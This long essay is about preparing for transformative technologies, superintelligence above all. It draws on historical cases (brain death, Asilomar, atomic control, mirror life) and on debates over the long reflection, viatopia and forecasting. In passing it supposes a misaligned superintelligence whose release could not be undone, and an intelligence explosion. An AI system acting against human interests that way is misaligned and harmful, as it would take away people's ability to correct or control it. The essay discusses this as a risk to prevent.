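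The essay describes a pause in AI development as preferable but probably not achievable. A commenter replied that if people can solve these problems, AI with human-level ability can too. According to the essay, however, AI will probably become good at AI research before it becomes good at philosophy, because trainers cannot easily judge whether a philosophical answer is right. An intelligence explosion could therefore happen before the philosophical problems are solved.

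This objection is strongest against plans that need a complete answer before anyone can act. But a legislature can require several officials to approve any order to a military AI system without first working out what makes a mind conscious.

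## Conceptual preparation: working out the questions before the decisions arrive

A legislature that wants several officials to approve every order to a military AI system has to decide what counts as an order. Suppose officials approve an instruction to defend a base, and the system then fires on a vehicle that none of them knew about. Lawyers could argue for months over whether the approval covered the shot. Conceptual preparation includes defining "order" before such a case arises.

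Conceptual preparation differs from forecasting because a definition makes no claim about the future. If someone predicts that half of all military drones will choose their own targets by 2030 and only a tenth do, the prediction is wrong, but a good definition of "order" is still useful. Conceptual preparation also differs from institutional planning, since a definition doesn't give anyone the power to refuse an order or the budget to investigate one. People still need at least a rough idea of the future to choose which concepts to work on.

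### How concepts can reduce disruption

The brain-based definition of death came after doctors already needed it. Mechanical ventilators, which spread through hospitals in the 1950s, could keep a patient's heart beating after the brain had permanently stopped working. Doctors and courts had long treated people as dead when their heart and breathing stopped, so by that standard the patient was alive. The question became urgent when surgeons began to need beating hearts for transplants. Christiaan Barnard performed the first human heart transplant in December 1967, but a Harvard committee did not propose a brain-based definition until August 1968.

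That same month, the surgeon Juro Wada carried out Japan's first heart transplant, and prosecutors later investigated him for murder. They dropped the case, but Japanese surgeons did not transplant another heart until 1999, two years after a law accepted brain death for transplants. An earlier definition might not have prevented the whole delay, because people also doubted that Wada's patient had needed a new heart. But it would have given surgeons, prosecutors and families a shared way to describe what had happened to the donor.

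Early discussion can also reveal conflicts of values. Some Orthodox Jews, for example, believe that a person is alive as long as the heart beats. New Jersey dealt with this conflict in 1991 by letting people refuse, on religious grounds, to be declared dead by the brain-based standard. But exposing a conflict can also make agreement harder. Rivals sometimes sign an agreement because its vague wording lets each side read it differently, and insisting on exact definitions could end the talks.

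Preparation also means that options already exist when a crisis makes change possible. The political scientist John Kingdon argued that policy changes when a recognised problem, a ready proposal and favourable politics come together, often only briefly. The Patriot Act became law 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, partly because officials had drafted many of its surveillance powers in the 1990s, when Congress rejected them. Legislators in a hurry tend to use whatever proposal is ready, whether or not it is the best, so it matters who prepares the proposals.

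### Judging a revolution in the dark

*Technological revolutions* (Bostrom, 2007) gives three reasons why people struggle to judge a technological revolution in its early stages. They cannot predict its long-term effects, it is unclear what part human choice plays in bringing it about, and it may change the culture, or even the human nature, of the people judging it.

The effects of a new technology can be hard to foresee. Johannes Gutenberg printed indulgences for the Catholic Church in the 1450s, and he could hardly have foreseen that presses would spread Martin Luther's attack on indulgences some sixty years later. Waiting until the effects are clear does not solve the problem, because by then the technology is often too entrenched to change. This difficulty is known as the Collingridge dilemma.

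Technological transitions can happen without anyone choosing them. Nobody decided that Britain should industrialise, so a philosopher who concluded in 1760 that it would be a mistake would have had no decision-maker to persuade. Similarly, if one laboratory gives up a line of research today, a competitor may soon take it up. People often have more influence over which technologies come first than over whether they arrive. In 2002 Bostrom proposed "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against them. For example, a funder cannot decide whether a revolution in biology happens, but it can pay for better vaccines before riskier work.

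The third difficulty is that people who grow up after a revolution judge it by standards it helped to form. LessWrong's entry *Technological revolution*, which summarises Bostrom's chapter, notes that past revolutions changed how people dealt with nature, whereas future ones could change human memory, mood and lifespan. If a drug made everyone content with their work, their contentment would be poor evidence that introducing the drug had been right. But today's values are not obviously a better standard, since later generations may have good reasons to reject some of them.

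Some useful work is possible despite these difficulties. Bostrom recommends looking for "crucial considerations", ideas that would overturn a strategy rather than just adjust it. For example, people who fund a safety technology would want to know early if it also made the dangerous technology it was meant to guard against much easier to build.

Another approach is to work out criteria that people with different values could accept. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public policy and superintelligent AI*, identify considerations that deserve more weight in long-term AI policy than in other areas, and group them under efficiency, allocation, population and process. One is that everyone should receive some of the benefits of superintelligence, because everyone would bear some of the risk. A libertarian and a socialist would still disagree about how much to share, but both would have a reason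 to support more sharing than they otherwise would. The paper leaves the design of policies to later work.

People can also agree in advance on how to argue. Bostrom's 2007 chapter discusses the convention against personal attacks in scientific debate. The convention sometimes excludes useful information, such as who funds a scientist, which can be relevant to whether others should trust her. Bostrom thinks it has wide support because experience has shown that debates without it tend to turn into feuds. Groups that expect to disagree about a new technology could adopt similar rules while they are still on good terms.

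Bostrom thinks people have made little use of the years since his 2014 book on superintelligence. "We could have used the intervening years to prepare," he writes on his website.

### Recombinant DNA: from a letter to a rulebook

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, producing recombinant DNA. Paul Berg of Stanford planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into a type of bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus causes tumours in hamsters, and when colleagues asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped, he postponed the experiment.

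In July 1974, Berg and ten other scientists published a letter in *Science* asking colleagues around the world to hold off on the experiments that worried them most. They acknowledged that the danger was possible but had not been demonstrated. In February 1975, around 140 people, mostly biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide whether and how the work could resume.

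The main concept they produced was graded containment, which matched the precautions for an experiment to its estimated risk. Low-risk work would need little more than good laboratory practice. Riskier work would need special laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them, and the most dangerous experiments would have to wait. Biologists who disagreed about whether the research was safe could now discuss how much protection a particular experiment needed.

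The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned this scheme into guidelines in June 1976, with four levels of laboratory containment. Laboratories it funded had to follow them. Congress debated several bills to regulate the research but passed none. From 1978 the NIH relaxed the guidelines as evidence accumulated that most of the work was less dangerous than people had feared, and by 1982 diabetics could buy human insulin made by bacteria. The original framework has lasted about fifty years, with many revisions, and NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes replacing the guidelines with a policy that covers all biohazards and reduces paperwork for low-risk research.

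Critics have long objected that Asilomar reduced a broad question to one about laboratory safety. The organisers left biological weapons and the genetic modification of people off the agenda. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that scientists alone had imposed and lifted the moratorium. The historian Susan Wright argued that treating the problem as one of containment excluded other questions from the policy debate, including who would control the technology and for what purposes.

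Berg later replied that there had been too little time, and that the other uses had seemed speculative and far off. Human genetic modification was indeed far off, since the first gene-edited babies were not born until 2018, but the Soviet Union was already setting up a secret programme to develop weapons with the new methods.

### Atomic energy: a good plan that nobody could carry out

In June 1945, a month before the first atomic test, seven scientists at the University of Chicago, led by the physicist James Franck, completed a report on the political consequences of the bomb. They argued that the United States could not keep its monopoly for more than a few years, because other countries' scientists already knew the basic physics. They thought a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust needed for an international agreement and start an arms race, so they recommended first demonstrating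 the bomb in an uninhabited place.

Franck took the report to Washington. Five days after the report was dated, a panel of four leading physicists advised the government that they saw no acceptable alternative to direct military use of the bomb. The Soviet Union, with some help from spies, tested its own bomb in August 1949. The Franck group had been right that the American monopoly would not last and that an arms race would follow, although nobody can know whether a demonstration of the bomb would have prevented either outcome.

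The most developed plan for international control came in March 1946 from a committee under Dean Acheson of the State Department and a board of consultants under David Lilienthal, who ran a public power company. The consultants, who included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, saw a flaw in relying on inspectors. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so an inspector would have to guess what its owners intended.

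Their solution was to divide atomic activities into dangerous and safe ones. An international authority would own and run the dangerous ones, such as uranium mines and enrichment plants, while countries could carry out the safe ones themselves under licence. If inspectors found a national enrichment plant, that alone would prove a violation, whatever the plant's stated purpose. The consultants overestimated how well engineers could make nuclear fuel unusable in bombs, but their main idea did not depend on that.

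The financier Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the United Nations in June 1946, adding punishments that no country could veto. The Soviet Union wanted the United States to give up its bombs first and discuss controls afterwards. The United States wanted effective controls in place before it gave up anything, and it tested two more bombs in the Pacific that July. By the end of the year, the talks had in practice failed.

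### What made the difference

The biologists could put their scheme into effect through the NIH, which already paid for much of the research and could attach conditions to its grants. The international atomic authority was only a proposal, and creating it required the consent of two rival governments.

Compliance also meant giving up far more in the atomic case. A biologist who waited for the guidelines might lose a few months' lead over a competitor. The Soviet Union would have had to open its territory to foreigners and accept that it might never have a bomb, while the United States would eventually have had to hand over its main military advantage. The NIH could also begin with strict rules and relax them as it learned more, but neither government could make its largest concession on a trial basis, because atomic knowledge and military secrets cannot be taken back once shared.

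The narrow agenda that critics of Asilomar object to probably helped it succeed, because setting aside weapons and human modification made it easier for participants to agree on laboratory precautions. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report could not set weapons aside, because they were the reason for it. Other fields can therefore learn only a limited amount from Asilomar, since narrowing the question does not make every danger manageable.

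The rules succeeded in the sense that laboratories adopted them. Nobody can tell how many accidents they prevented, since most of the experiments turned out to be safe. The work on atomic energy was not wasted either. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, took on inspection but not ownership, and diplomats still argue about which countries should be allowed to enrich uranium.

### Mirror life: drawing the line early

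Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right gloves, but known life uses almost entirely one form of each. Mirror life would be an organism built from the opposite forms, and nobody has made one. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* describes a December 2024 warning in *Science* from a group of prominent scientists, who said mirror bacteria might escape control and cause severe infections because immune systems often can't recognise mirror-image molecules. Several of the scientists had seen such organisms as a long-term goal until their own analysis changed their minds. The group thought making mirror bacteria was at least a decade away.

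Their most useful concept was the distinction between mirror molecules and mirror organisms. Mirror molecules may make longer-lasting drugs and cannot reproduce, so work on them could continue, while nobody would try to build a living mirror cell. Like the division between dangerous and safe atomic activities, this distinction lets regulators stop the most dangerous work without banning a whole field. It is less clear how they should treat the steps in between. *Mirror life research trajectories*, from the policy research institute RAND, notes that there is no established way to decide which research to restrict and which to monitor.

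The danger of mirror life is uncertain because it is inferred from known biology and has not been observed. KZ24's *Опасность зеркальной жизни* reports that British scientific advisers point out that reversed molecules might help a bacterium evade immunity but also make it harder to infect ordinary cells. RAND's researchers nevertheless think governments should act now because, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, there may be few reliable warning signs, and it may be too late to prevent the harm once the first organism exists. The NIH's approach of starting with strict rules and adjusting them after experience would not work if the first organism could cause irreversible harm.

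The first major policy response came less than two years after the warning, when the US government released a new policy on 28 July 2026. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* explains that the policy bars federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which broadly means work that could make a biological agent more harmful. The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson, in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, welcomes a footnote that includes the creation of mirror organisms. Researchers who break the rules can lose their federal funding and be barred from new grants for up to five years.

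Few people seem to have noticed the footnote. Three days later, Parker, Crawford and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* that governments had not yet set out policy responses. They also found that few non-specialists had heard of mirror life, and advised governments to choose their analogies carefully when explaining it.

The policy's main weakness is that it covers only research connected with federal funding. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) reports that no government has yet banned mirror-life research by law, and that scientists disagree about whether a ban now would be sensible. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) notes that even some scientists who want tighter regulation fear the vague wording of the rules on other pathogens will make it harder to know what the government will fund. A clear rule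 on mirror organisms could lose support if it remains part of a policy that many biologists consider confused.

Funders can refuse to pay for work on mirror life, as the NIH could with recombinant DNA, but prevention eventually requires the cooperation of every country able to create it, as atomic control did. RAND's researchers therefore want the United States to work with China from the start. An agreement should be easier to reach than in 1946, because a mirror bacterium that spread would also endanger the country that made it. But that argument will not persuade a government that doubts the danger or believes it could control the organism.

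### Nordmann's objection to speculative ethics

In *If and Then*, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2007) argues that much ethical work on future technologies does more harm than good. He found a recurring pattern in debates over nanotechnology and human enhancement, which he called "if and then". A writer begins with a technology that might be possible, stops treating it as hypothetical, and goes on to a consequence that seems to demand attention now.

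His clearest example is immortality. It is reasonable to say that if people could stop ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment was like murder. But some advocates of life extension already treat anyone who questions the research as complicit in people's deaths, even though nobody knows whether the research can succeed.

Nordmann objects to this for three reasons. Ethical attention is scarce, so time spent on improbable technologies is taken from actual ones. Debating improbable technologies, even to oppose them, also makes them seem more likely than they are. Finally, he thinks people have no sound standpoint from which to judge a future in which human beings themselves have changed. They could appeal to a fixed human nature, which history does not support, or to present conditions, which would no longer hold in that future. Otherwise they must claim to know what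 is good for future people or give up judging altogether. This is close to Bostrom's third difficulty, but Nordmann concludes that people should instead ask why anyone should accept a particular technological promise now.

Nordmann contrasts these debates with the response to global warming, in which people first looked for evidence that the trend was real and then asked how to stop it. Nobody, he notes, called for an ethics of life under water. He criticises Bostrom for writing that people should consider the possibility of human-level AI within 50 years because they could not assume it was impossible. Nordmann thinks this puts the burden of proof on the wrong side.

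Nineteen years later, his examples have fared differently.

| What people in 2007 thought might come | What they thought it would require | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct links between brains and machines | Protection for private thoughts | Implants can turn attempted speech into text, and Chile and Colorado have laws protecting brain data |
| Molecular manufacturing | An economy organised for abundance | Nobody has achieved it |
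| Machines that act with little supervision | Criminal liability for machines | AI agents can work alone for hours, but criminal law still holds people and companies responsible |
| Unlimited lifespans | A duty to support the research | No treatment comes close |

Brain implants are a good test because Nordmann mocked a specific extrapolation about them. Patients had gone from sending 2 bits a minute in 2002 to 40 in 2006, and the draft minutes of a workshop suggested that they might reach the speed of natural speech by 2020. In 2023, two American teams reported speeds of 62 and 78 words a minute, up to about half the speed of ordinary conversation. The extrapolation was too optimistic, but early work on privacy would have been useful, whereas early work on molecular manufacturing has so far been of little practical use. Nordmann was therefore right that being unable to rule something out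 is a weak reason to prepare for it, since that reasoning applies equally to every row of the table, but his own judgement of which futures were incredible was also unreliable.

His point about scarce attention also depends on how much is at stake. Suppose a month's work on a present problem would save 100 people from injury. A month's work on a future technology could save more, but only if the technology arrives, which has a 5 per cent chance, and the work still applies when it does, which has a 20 per cent chance. The early work therefore has a 1 per cent chance of being useful, so it is better only if it would save more than 10,000 people when it is useful. A serious pandemic easily reaches that scale. But anyone can justify early work by imagining a large enough disaster, so they also need evidence for both probabilities, as Nordmann asks.

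Nordmann thinks ethicists sometimes do well to wait, as they did with nanotechnology until evidence about the toxicity of tiny particles gave them a real problem to discuss. Waiting works when early harms are small enough to learn from. RAND's *Mirror Life* explains why it would fail for mirror bacteria, where the first real problem could already be beyond control. The mirror-life warning also largely answers Nordmann's preferred question, because it concerns which research should get support from laboratories and funders today.

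Armin Grunwald, a German philosopher of technology, takes a middle position on speculation about future technologies. He accepts it if writers make clear what they know and what they are guessing, but he thinks it should count as exploratory philosophy, not applied ethics. On this view, a study of whether a copied mind would be the same person could help people understand what they mean by a person, but a parliament should not use it to decide what law to pass. This distinction is harder to keep when laws take years to write, because legislators may have to start from the exploratory work before better evidence exists.

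## Choosing a direction without knowing the destination

A parliament that has to write a law before the evidence is available still needs to know what it wants the law to achieve. This is hard to settle in a transformative transition, because people disagree about what a good society would be and past ideals now look objectionable. Plato's *Republic* forbids parents in the ruling class to know which children are theirs, and the ideal society in Thomas More's *Utopia* (1516) keeps slaves.

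The table compares four ways of choosing an aim.

| Approach | What it aims at | What it permits during the transition | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utopian planning | An ideal society, described in advance | Large sacrifices, if they bring the ideal closer | The ideal is wrong and nobody can stop the plan |
| Piecemeal engineering and protopia | Solving the most urgent problem, then the next | Small reforms that people can undo | Several huge problems arrive at once, or one mistake is permanent |
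| Long reflection | Working out what is valuable before acting on it | Ordinary life and most research, but no radical steps | It needs enforcement for centuries, or never ends |
| Viatopia | A society able to steer itself well | Whatever leaves people better able to choose later | It is too vague to settle disputes, or its builders keep control |

### Blueprints and repairs

In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), the philosopher Karl Popper made the classic case against blueprints for society. He argued that rebuilding a whole society takes many years and strong central power. People will complain, and planners who treat every complaint as obstruction stop hearing about their own mistakes. Their successors may also prefer a different ideal, in which case the early sacrifices achieved nothing.

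Tanzania ran into the first two problems. President Julius Nyerere wanted a country of cooperative farming villages, and from 1967 he asked people to form them. Few did, so between 1973 and 1976 the government moved at least five million people, many of them by force. Officials often chose sites near roads and far from good fields. Harvests fell sharply, although this was partly due to drought.

Popper's alternative was "piecemeal social engineering", in which reformers look for the most urgent evils and change one institution at a time. He thought people could agree that hunger was bad much more easily than they could agree on an ideal society. If a reform of health insurance failed, the damage would be limited and the next government could repair it. Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired* magazine, later coined "protopia" for a society that gets slightly better each year even as its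 solutions create new problems.

In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill treats Popper and Kelly as holding the same view, though Popper was advising reformers and Kelly was mainly describing how progress happens. MacAskill sees much merit in the view but thinks it cannot guide the transition to superintelligence, when people will have to rank many huge problems that arrive together. Popper did propose starting with the worst suffering, but this gives little weight to dangers that have no victims yet.

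### The long reflection and Hanson's objection

Ord and MacAskill proposed postponing the choice as another way to avoid building the wrong ideal. *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) includes a definition from the Global Priorities Institute in Oxford, which describes the long reflection as a period of perhaps tens of thousands of years in which civilisation works out what is ultimately of value before making an irreversible decision, such as whether to settle other stars.

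In *The Precipice*, Ord puts existential security first, the long reflection second and achieving humanity's potential third. Security has to come early because state risk accumulates the longer humanity waits. With a 0.1 per cent yearly risk of extinction, humanity would have about one chance in 22,000 of surviving 10,000 years. A 99 per cent chance would require a yearly risk of about one in a million, roughly Ord's estimate for all natural dangers combined.

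The economist Robin Hanson published the best-known objection in 2021 as *Long reflection is crazy bad idea*, on his blog Overcoming Bias. It runs as follows:

1. Many irreversible changes come from small choices that millions of people make in similar ways, and within a few decades these add up to something nobody could afford to undo.
2. Preventing such changes for centuries would take far more intrusive coordination than preventing nuclear war. It would amount to a world government.
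3. People who grew up in such a static world would come to think it proper, or even ideal.
4. If ending the arrangement required a strong consensus, a small group could block it, so it might last forever.

Car ownership is an example of the first step. Nobody decided that American cities should depend on cars, but rebuilding them now would be enormously expensive.

Ord has called this a straw man. In the online discussion of Wei Dai's *The Long (Self-)Correction*, he wrote that neither he nor MacAskill had proposed banning all new technology until the reflection was over. They meant to postpone radical choices, such as building superintelligence or spreading through the galaxy. Ord also opposes any formal structure for the reflection, because philosophy and politics have made progress over three thousand years without one.

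This answers much of the second step, since society could leave most small choices alone. But the passages of *The Precipice* that Hanson quotes also list genetic improvement of human biology among the steps that should wait. A launch towards another star would be hard to hide, whereas enforcing a rule on genetic changes would mean inspecting fertility clinics in every country. Ord's preference for informality also leaves open who would decide that a technology was too radical, or that the reflection had gone on long enough. Stocker, in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, doubts that it would ever end, and asks why people who could manage 10,000 years of joint philosophy would want to stop.

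EA Forum's *Long reflection* raises the concern that steps to make humanity safe may also close off options. An agency with the power to inspect every laboratory on Earth would reduce the risk from engineered diseases, but later generations might be unable to abolish the agency. If security and open options conflict in this way, society cannot pursue them in separate phases.

People might also become worse at thinking during the wait. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* considers a version of the long reflection that severely limits economic growth, though it accepts that the original proposal may not require this. It argues that war and commerce punish people who misunderstand the world, and that without such pressure, ideas may spread because they are pleasant to believe or help people win status. In an economy that did not grow, people could get richer only at one another's expense,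 so moral arguments would often be propaganda.

The essay uses Japan as its historical example. The country shut out most foreigners from the 1630s to the 1850s and, as far as the author knows, produced no great advance in that time. That judgment is too harsh, because the surgeon Hanaoka Seishū operated under general anaesthesia in 1804, about forty years before Western surgeons did, though hardly anyone abroad learned of it.

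The essay makes a better point about migration. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill suggests that fairly free migration would help people compare societies, since moving to a society is some evidence that it is better for the migrant. He also suggests that international rules might have to stop any country from becoming populous enough to dominate the rest. But if the most attractive country reached its limit, it would have to turn people away, and migration would no longer provide that evidence.

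In his essay, Dai argues that time to reflect is not enough, because people are bad at philosophy and long-term strategy, do not realise how bad they are, and often use morality to compete for status. He therefore wants a long "self-correction" before anyone builds superintelligence, though he warns that it might fail. Ord replied that he saw reflection and self-correction as parts of the same thing. However, Ord would deal with the immediate dangers before reflecting, whereas Dai doubts that people with these flaws can make themselves secure first.

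### Viatopia

MacAskill's more recent proposal requires less agreement about the future. He uses the name viatopia for an intermediate stage in which society is "on track for a near-best future" even if nobody yet knows what that future looks like. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, he explained that "near-best" means at least 90 per cent as good as the best future people could have. He compares viatopia to high ground that lost travellers can sensibly climb before they know where they want to go. The long reflection would be one form of viatopia, but Ord places it before superintelligence, whereas MacAskill introduces viatopia as an answer to what should come after superintelligence.

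The first part of viatopia adapts an idea from the philosopher John Rawls. Rawls used the term "primary goods" for things that rational people want whatever else they want, such as health, freedom of thought and some wealth. MacAskill suggests that societies have primary goods too, including material abundance, scientific and technological ability, gains from trade, the ability to avoid war, and a very low risk of catastrophe.

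A rich and safe society could still choose badly, so the second part consists of conditions for choosing well. People should keep many futures possible and be able and motivated to examine their values. Public debate should favour better arguments over time, and decision procedures should help people get what they value. These arrangements should be hard for anyone to overturn. MacAskill calls the list provisional and leaves the concrete design to later essays.

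Thomas Nagel argued in the 1970s that Rawls's primary goods are less neutral than they look, because they help people with individualistic plans more than people who want to live in a close community with shared beliefs. The same objection applies here. An Amish community may see powerful technology as a threat to the life it values, even if its members remain free to refuse it. A person who thinks scripture has already settled how to live has little reason to want institutions that keep the question open.

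MacAskill could reply that some goods on his list have much wider support than others. For example, both the Amish and the engineers would want to prevent a pandemic that kills everyone. This reply supports low risk and the avoidance of war better than it supports abundance, so a viatopia that aimed for real neutrality would have a shorter list. It would also need to protect communities that do not want the other goods.

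Another worry is that keeping everyone's support leads to a bland compromise. In the discussion under *peterbarnett's Shortform*, a commenter replies that Forethought is working on how civilisation can reach a point where it makes good decisions, and has not chosen the outcome. Charbel Raphael, responding to the original essay, likes viatopia as a shared aim but says that shared values "usually emerge from history, not design". He would combine it with local experiments and a budget for solving urgent problems one by one.

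Institutions meant to keep options open need to be stable, but if nobody can overturn them, they are themselves locked in. MacAskill, as summarized by Wiblin (2026), proposes following the American Constitutional Convention by fixing a decision process that leaves room for experiment, rather than fixing an outcome. The precedent is mixed, because people with something to lose can write their preferred outcome into the process. The Constitution of 1787 lets later generations amend almost anything, but it barred any amendment before 1808 that would have let Congress ban the slave trade, and no ordinary amendment can remove each state's equal vote in the Senate.

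A second answer is to give laws and institutions expiry dates. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill proposes that major new ones should lapse unless people renew them, perhaps after 20 years or after computers have done a set amount of work. The second deadline would arrive sooner if AI sped up change. Thomas Jefferson wanted all laws to expire after 19 years. The countries that created Intelsat, the first global satellite network, began with an interim agreement, opened talks on a permanent one after five years and brought the permanent agreement into force four years later. Other governments joined the United States more readily because the first terms were temporary.

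However, renewal can become routine. Congress set many of the Patriot Act's surveillance powers to expire at the end of 2005, then made most of them permanent in 2006. An expiry date can also remove a safeguard when it matters most. For example, a rule against using AI to stage a coup should not lapse just as someone becomes able to do so.

### Cure disease sooner, or slow down?

In his essay, MacAskill asks whether society should accelerate AI to cure disease and create abundance, or slow down and invest in wisdom, security and coordination. A utopian planner answers according to a blueprint of the ideal society and gives little weight to evidence about the size of the risk. A planner whose ideal is a world without disease will hurry, while one who wants a world without thinking machines will stop.

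Popper's advice could support moving either quickly or cautiously toward superintelligence. Disease kills tens of thousands of people every day, while no superintelligence has yet harmed anyone, so disease is the more urgent evil. MacAskill fears that a protopian would therefore take the short-term gain. But Popper also told reformers to prefer steps they could correct, and nobody knows how to undo the release of a misaligned superintelligence. Someone who followed that advice might go more slowly than MacAskill would.

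Ord would delay superintelligence until people could be sure that the risk was low or unavoidable, and meanwhile build narrower and safer tools, such as theorem provers. Narrow tools could still help find many cures, but some people would die of diseases that superintelligence might have cured sooner. Ord would ideally give the reflection thousands of years, so the loss to people alive now could be very large.

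Viatopia does not immediately settle whether to slow AI development, because abundance and low risk are both on the list and neither has a weight. MacAskill's answer depends on when the slowdown happens. He told 80,000 Hours in February 2026 that he opposed a pause on training more capable models at that stage, because the companies behind the leaders, some of them less careful, would catch up. Like Bostrom, he also feared that chips would pile up during the pause and cause a sudden jump in capability when training resumed. He thought other measures would achieve more, such as a law requiring companies to publish rules for their models and prove that the models follow them.

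He does want to slow down, and perhaps stop and start, once AI can take over AI research. His reasons resemble Bostrom's for a late pause. By then, researchers would have AI to help them and nearly dangerous systems to study, and more governments would understand the danger. He suggests that a panel of experts, including some sceptics, could declare when an intelligence explosion had begun, so that countries would meet to decide what to do. METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests that this stage may be approaching but has not yet arrived.

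MacAskill's reasons against an immediate pause are mostly forecasts about competitors and computer chips. Someone who shared his aim but expected rivals to respect a pause, and chip factories to slow down too, could reasonably want one. Viatopia tells people to ask which course leaves society better able to steer, but to answer that, they need evidence about rivals and technology.

Bostrom and colleagues offer a way to make progress without agreeing on an aim. They call it a "vector field" approach, after the mathematical term for a space with an arrow attached to every point. Each point is someone's present political position, and the arrow shows which way the special circumstances of superintelligence should move it. A person who currently gives a goal the weight X should, in light of those circumstances (Y), give it the weight f_Y(X).

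Suppose one minister gives safety a weight of 2 out of 10 in technology policy and another gives it 6. If superintelligence could cause extinction, both might have reason to raise their weight by 2. They would still disagree, at 4 and 8, but both could vote for stricter testing than the country has now. The method works only if the arrows form a pattern, because if each ideology needed its own rule, f would just be a list of separate answers.

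Bostrom and colleagues group their policy considerations under four headings. Efficiency is about protecting and enlarging the total benefit, and allocation is about who receives it. Population covers which new beings people create, including digital minds, and how to treat them. Process is about making decisions wisely and fast enough to keep up with events.

The considerations under efficiency conflict over how fast AI should advance. One is that progress should come soon enough to benefit people alive today, while others are to avoid destruction by AI and a race in which developers neglect safety. Bostrom and colleagues accept that the weight people give to early benefits depends on their values, so the method does not determine a launch date, but it can help identify measures that both sides should want. One of their criteria is how much good safety work a path would include, so a slow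 path with no safety research could be worse than a faster one with a lot.

### Who holds power in the meantime

Somebody has to keep society safe while it works out where to go. Bostrom and colleagues mention the option of letting one actor gain a decisive advantage, which it could use to stabilise the world if rivals failed to cooperate. MacAskill thinks this is unlikely to lead to a near-best future. He told Wiblin that any single ruler probably has mistaken values, and that people who win total power are often unusually cruel. Such a ruler also hears little criticism, so has less chance of improving.

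But MacAskill and his colleagues at Forethought have also designed an international project to build superintelligence, led mainly by democracies. Wiblin told him that some readers had called it dystopian, because the project would have to eliminate its competitors to stay ahead. MacAskill admitted "a huge tension" and said he was looking for the best version of such a project. He thought it would be safer than one run by the United States alone, because any one democracy might become authoritarian during the transition, but five probably would not all do so. Each member country would also want the project's AI to refuse to help anyone stage a coup in a member country.

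The safety added by extra members depends on how they share control. Suppose each of five countries has an independent 20 per cent chance of becoming authoritarian. The chance that all five do is about 0.03 per cent, and the chance that enough do to outvote the others, at least three, is about 6 per cent. But if one country hosts all the computers and could seize them, its 20 per cent chance matters most. The risks are also unlikely to be independent, since the same AI systems would tempt all five governments.

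MacAskill would therefore like America's democratic allies to build more data centres and make more of the most advanced chips themselves. Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan already control essential parts of the supply chain, and new chip factories take years to build. This would give them bargaining power early in an intelligence explosion, but only until the leading country could make everything it needed.

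## How much of a technological transition can be forecast

A country that wants its own chip factories before an intelligence explosion has to start building years ahead, so it needs some idea of what is coming and when. A forecast about a new technology may concern whether a capability will exist, when it will arrive, how widely people will use it, or how it will affect society.

A forecaster can be right that a technology will be possible but wrong about when people will adopt it or what its effects will be. The American telephone company AT&T showed its Picturephone at the New York World's Fair in 1964, which soon proved right anyone who had predicted that video calls would be possible. AT&T began selling the service in 1970 and expected a million sets by 1980, but it never had more than about 500 in use. Most people only started making video calls decades later, over the internet and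 at almost no cost. Hardly anyone in 1964 could have predicted that these calls would keep offices running through a pandemic.

### Scoring old forecasts

In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed a hundred innovations they thought very likely before 2000. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight experts rate each forecast on a five-point scale, from "Bingo" to "What were they thinking?". About 45 per cent of the forecasts averaged at least "Okay", the second-best grade, which Albright counted as accurate. The experts gave some of their best ratings to satellite broadcasts to homes and the business use of computers, and some of their worst to human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

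Forecasts about computers and communication were about 80 per cent correct, so forecasts in the other fields were less accurate than the overall figure. The economist John Kay points out that someone in 1966 who extrapolated past progress would have expected far more than happened in transport, materials and medicines, and too little only in electronics.

Muehlhauser (2016) argues in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* that Kahn and Wiener were also much too confident. They gave a second list of 25 "less likely" innovations, on which they would have bet at even money, give or take a factor of five, which implies probabilities between about 17 and 83 per cent. Each item on the main list should therefore have had a chance above 83 per cent, yet fewer than half came true in time. Some of the others may only be late, and Albright's scale had a separate grade for innovations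 that had not happened yet but still might.

Forecasts about social effects seem to be the least reliable. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared Americans' predictions from that period with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were coming true, and predictions about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself. Specialists in the relevant field did no better than other people. Effects may be harder to predict because they depend on several earlier steps. If a forecaster has a 70 per cent chance of being right about each of a capability, its use and people's response to it, and these chances are independent, the chance of being right about all three is 34 per cent.

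Muehlhauser later looked for other long-range forecasts to score and found it hard to learn much from them. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, his review of forecasts made at least ten years ahead, gives seven reasons:

1. Many forecasts are too vague to check. A 1964 forecast said that a central data store with "wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. It came true in different decades depending on whether "wide access" means thousands of people or billions.
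2. Even a precise forecast may need records that nobody kept.
3. Forecasters rarely gave probabilities. Being right half the time is a good result for someone who claimed 50 per cent confidence and a poor one for someone who claimed 90.
4. Nobody put the same questions to a comparison group, so it is unclear which forecasts were easy.
5. Few sponsors planned to check the results, which gave forecasters little reason to try hard.
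6. Few studies can show which methods made forecasts better.
7. Past forecasts may differ too much from the ones people need now.

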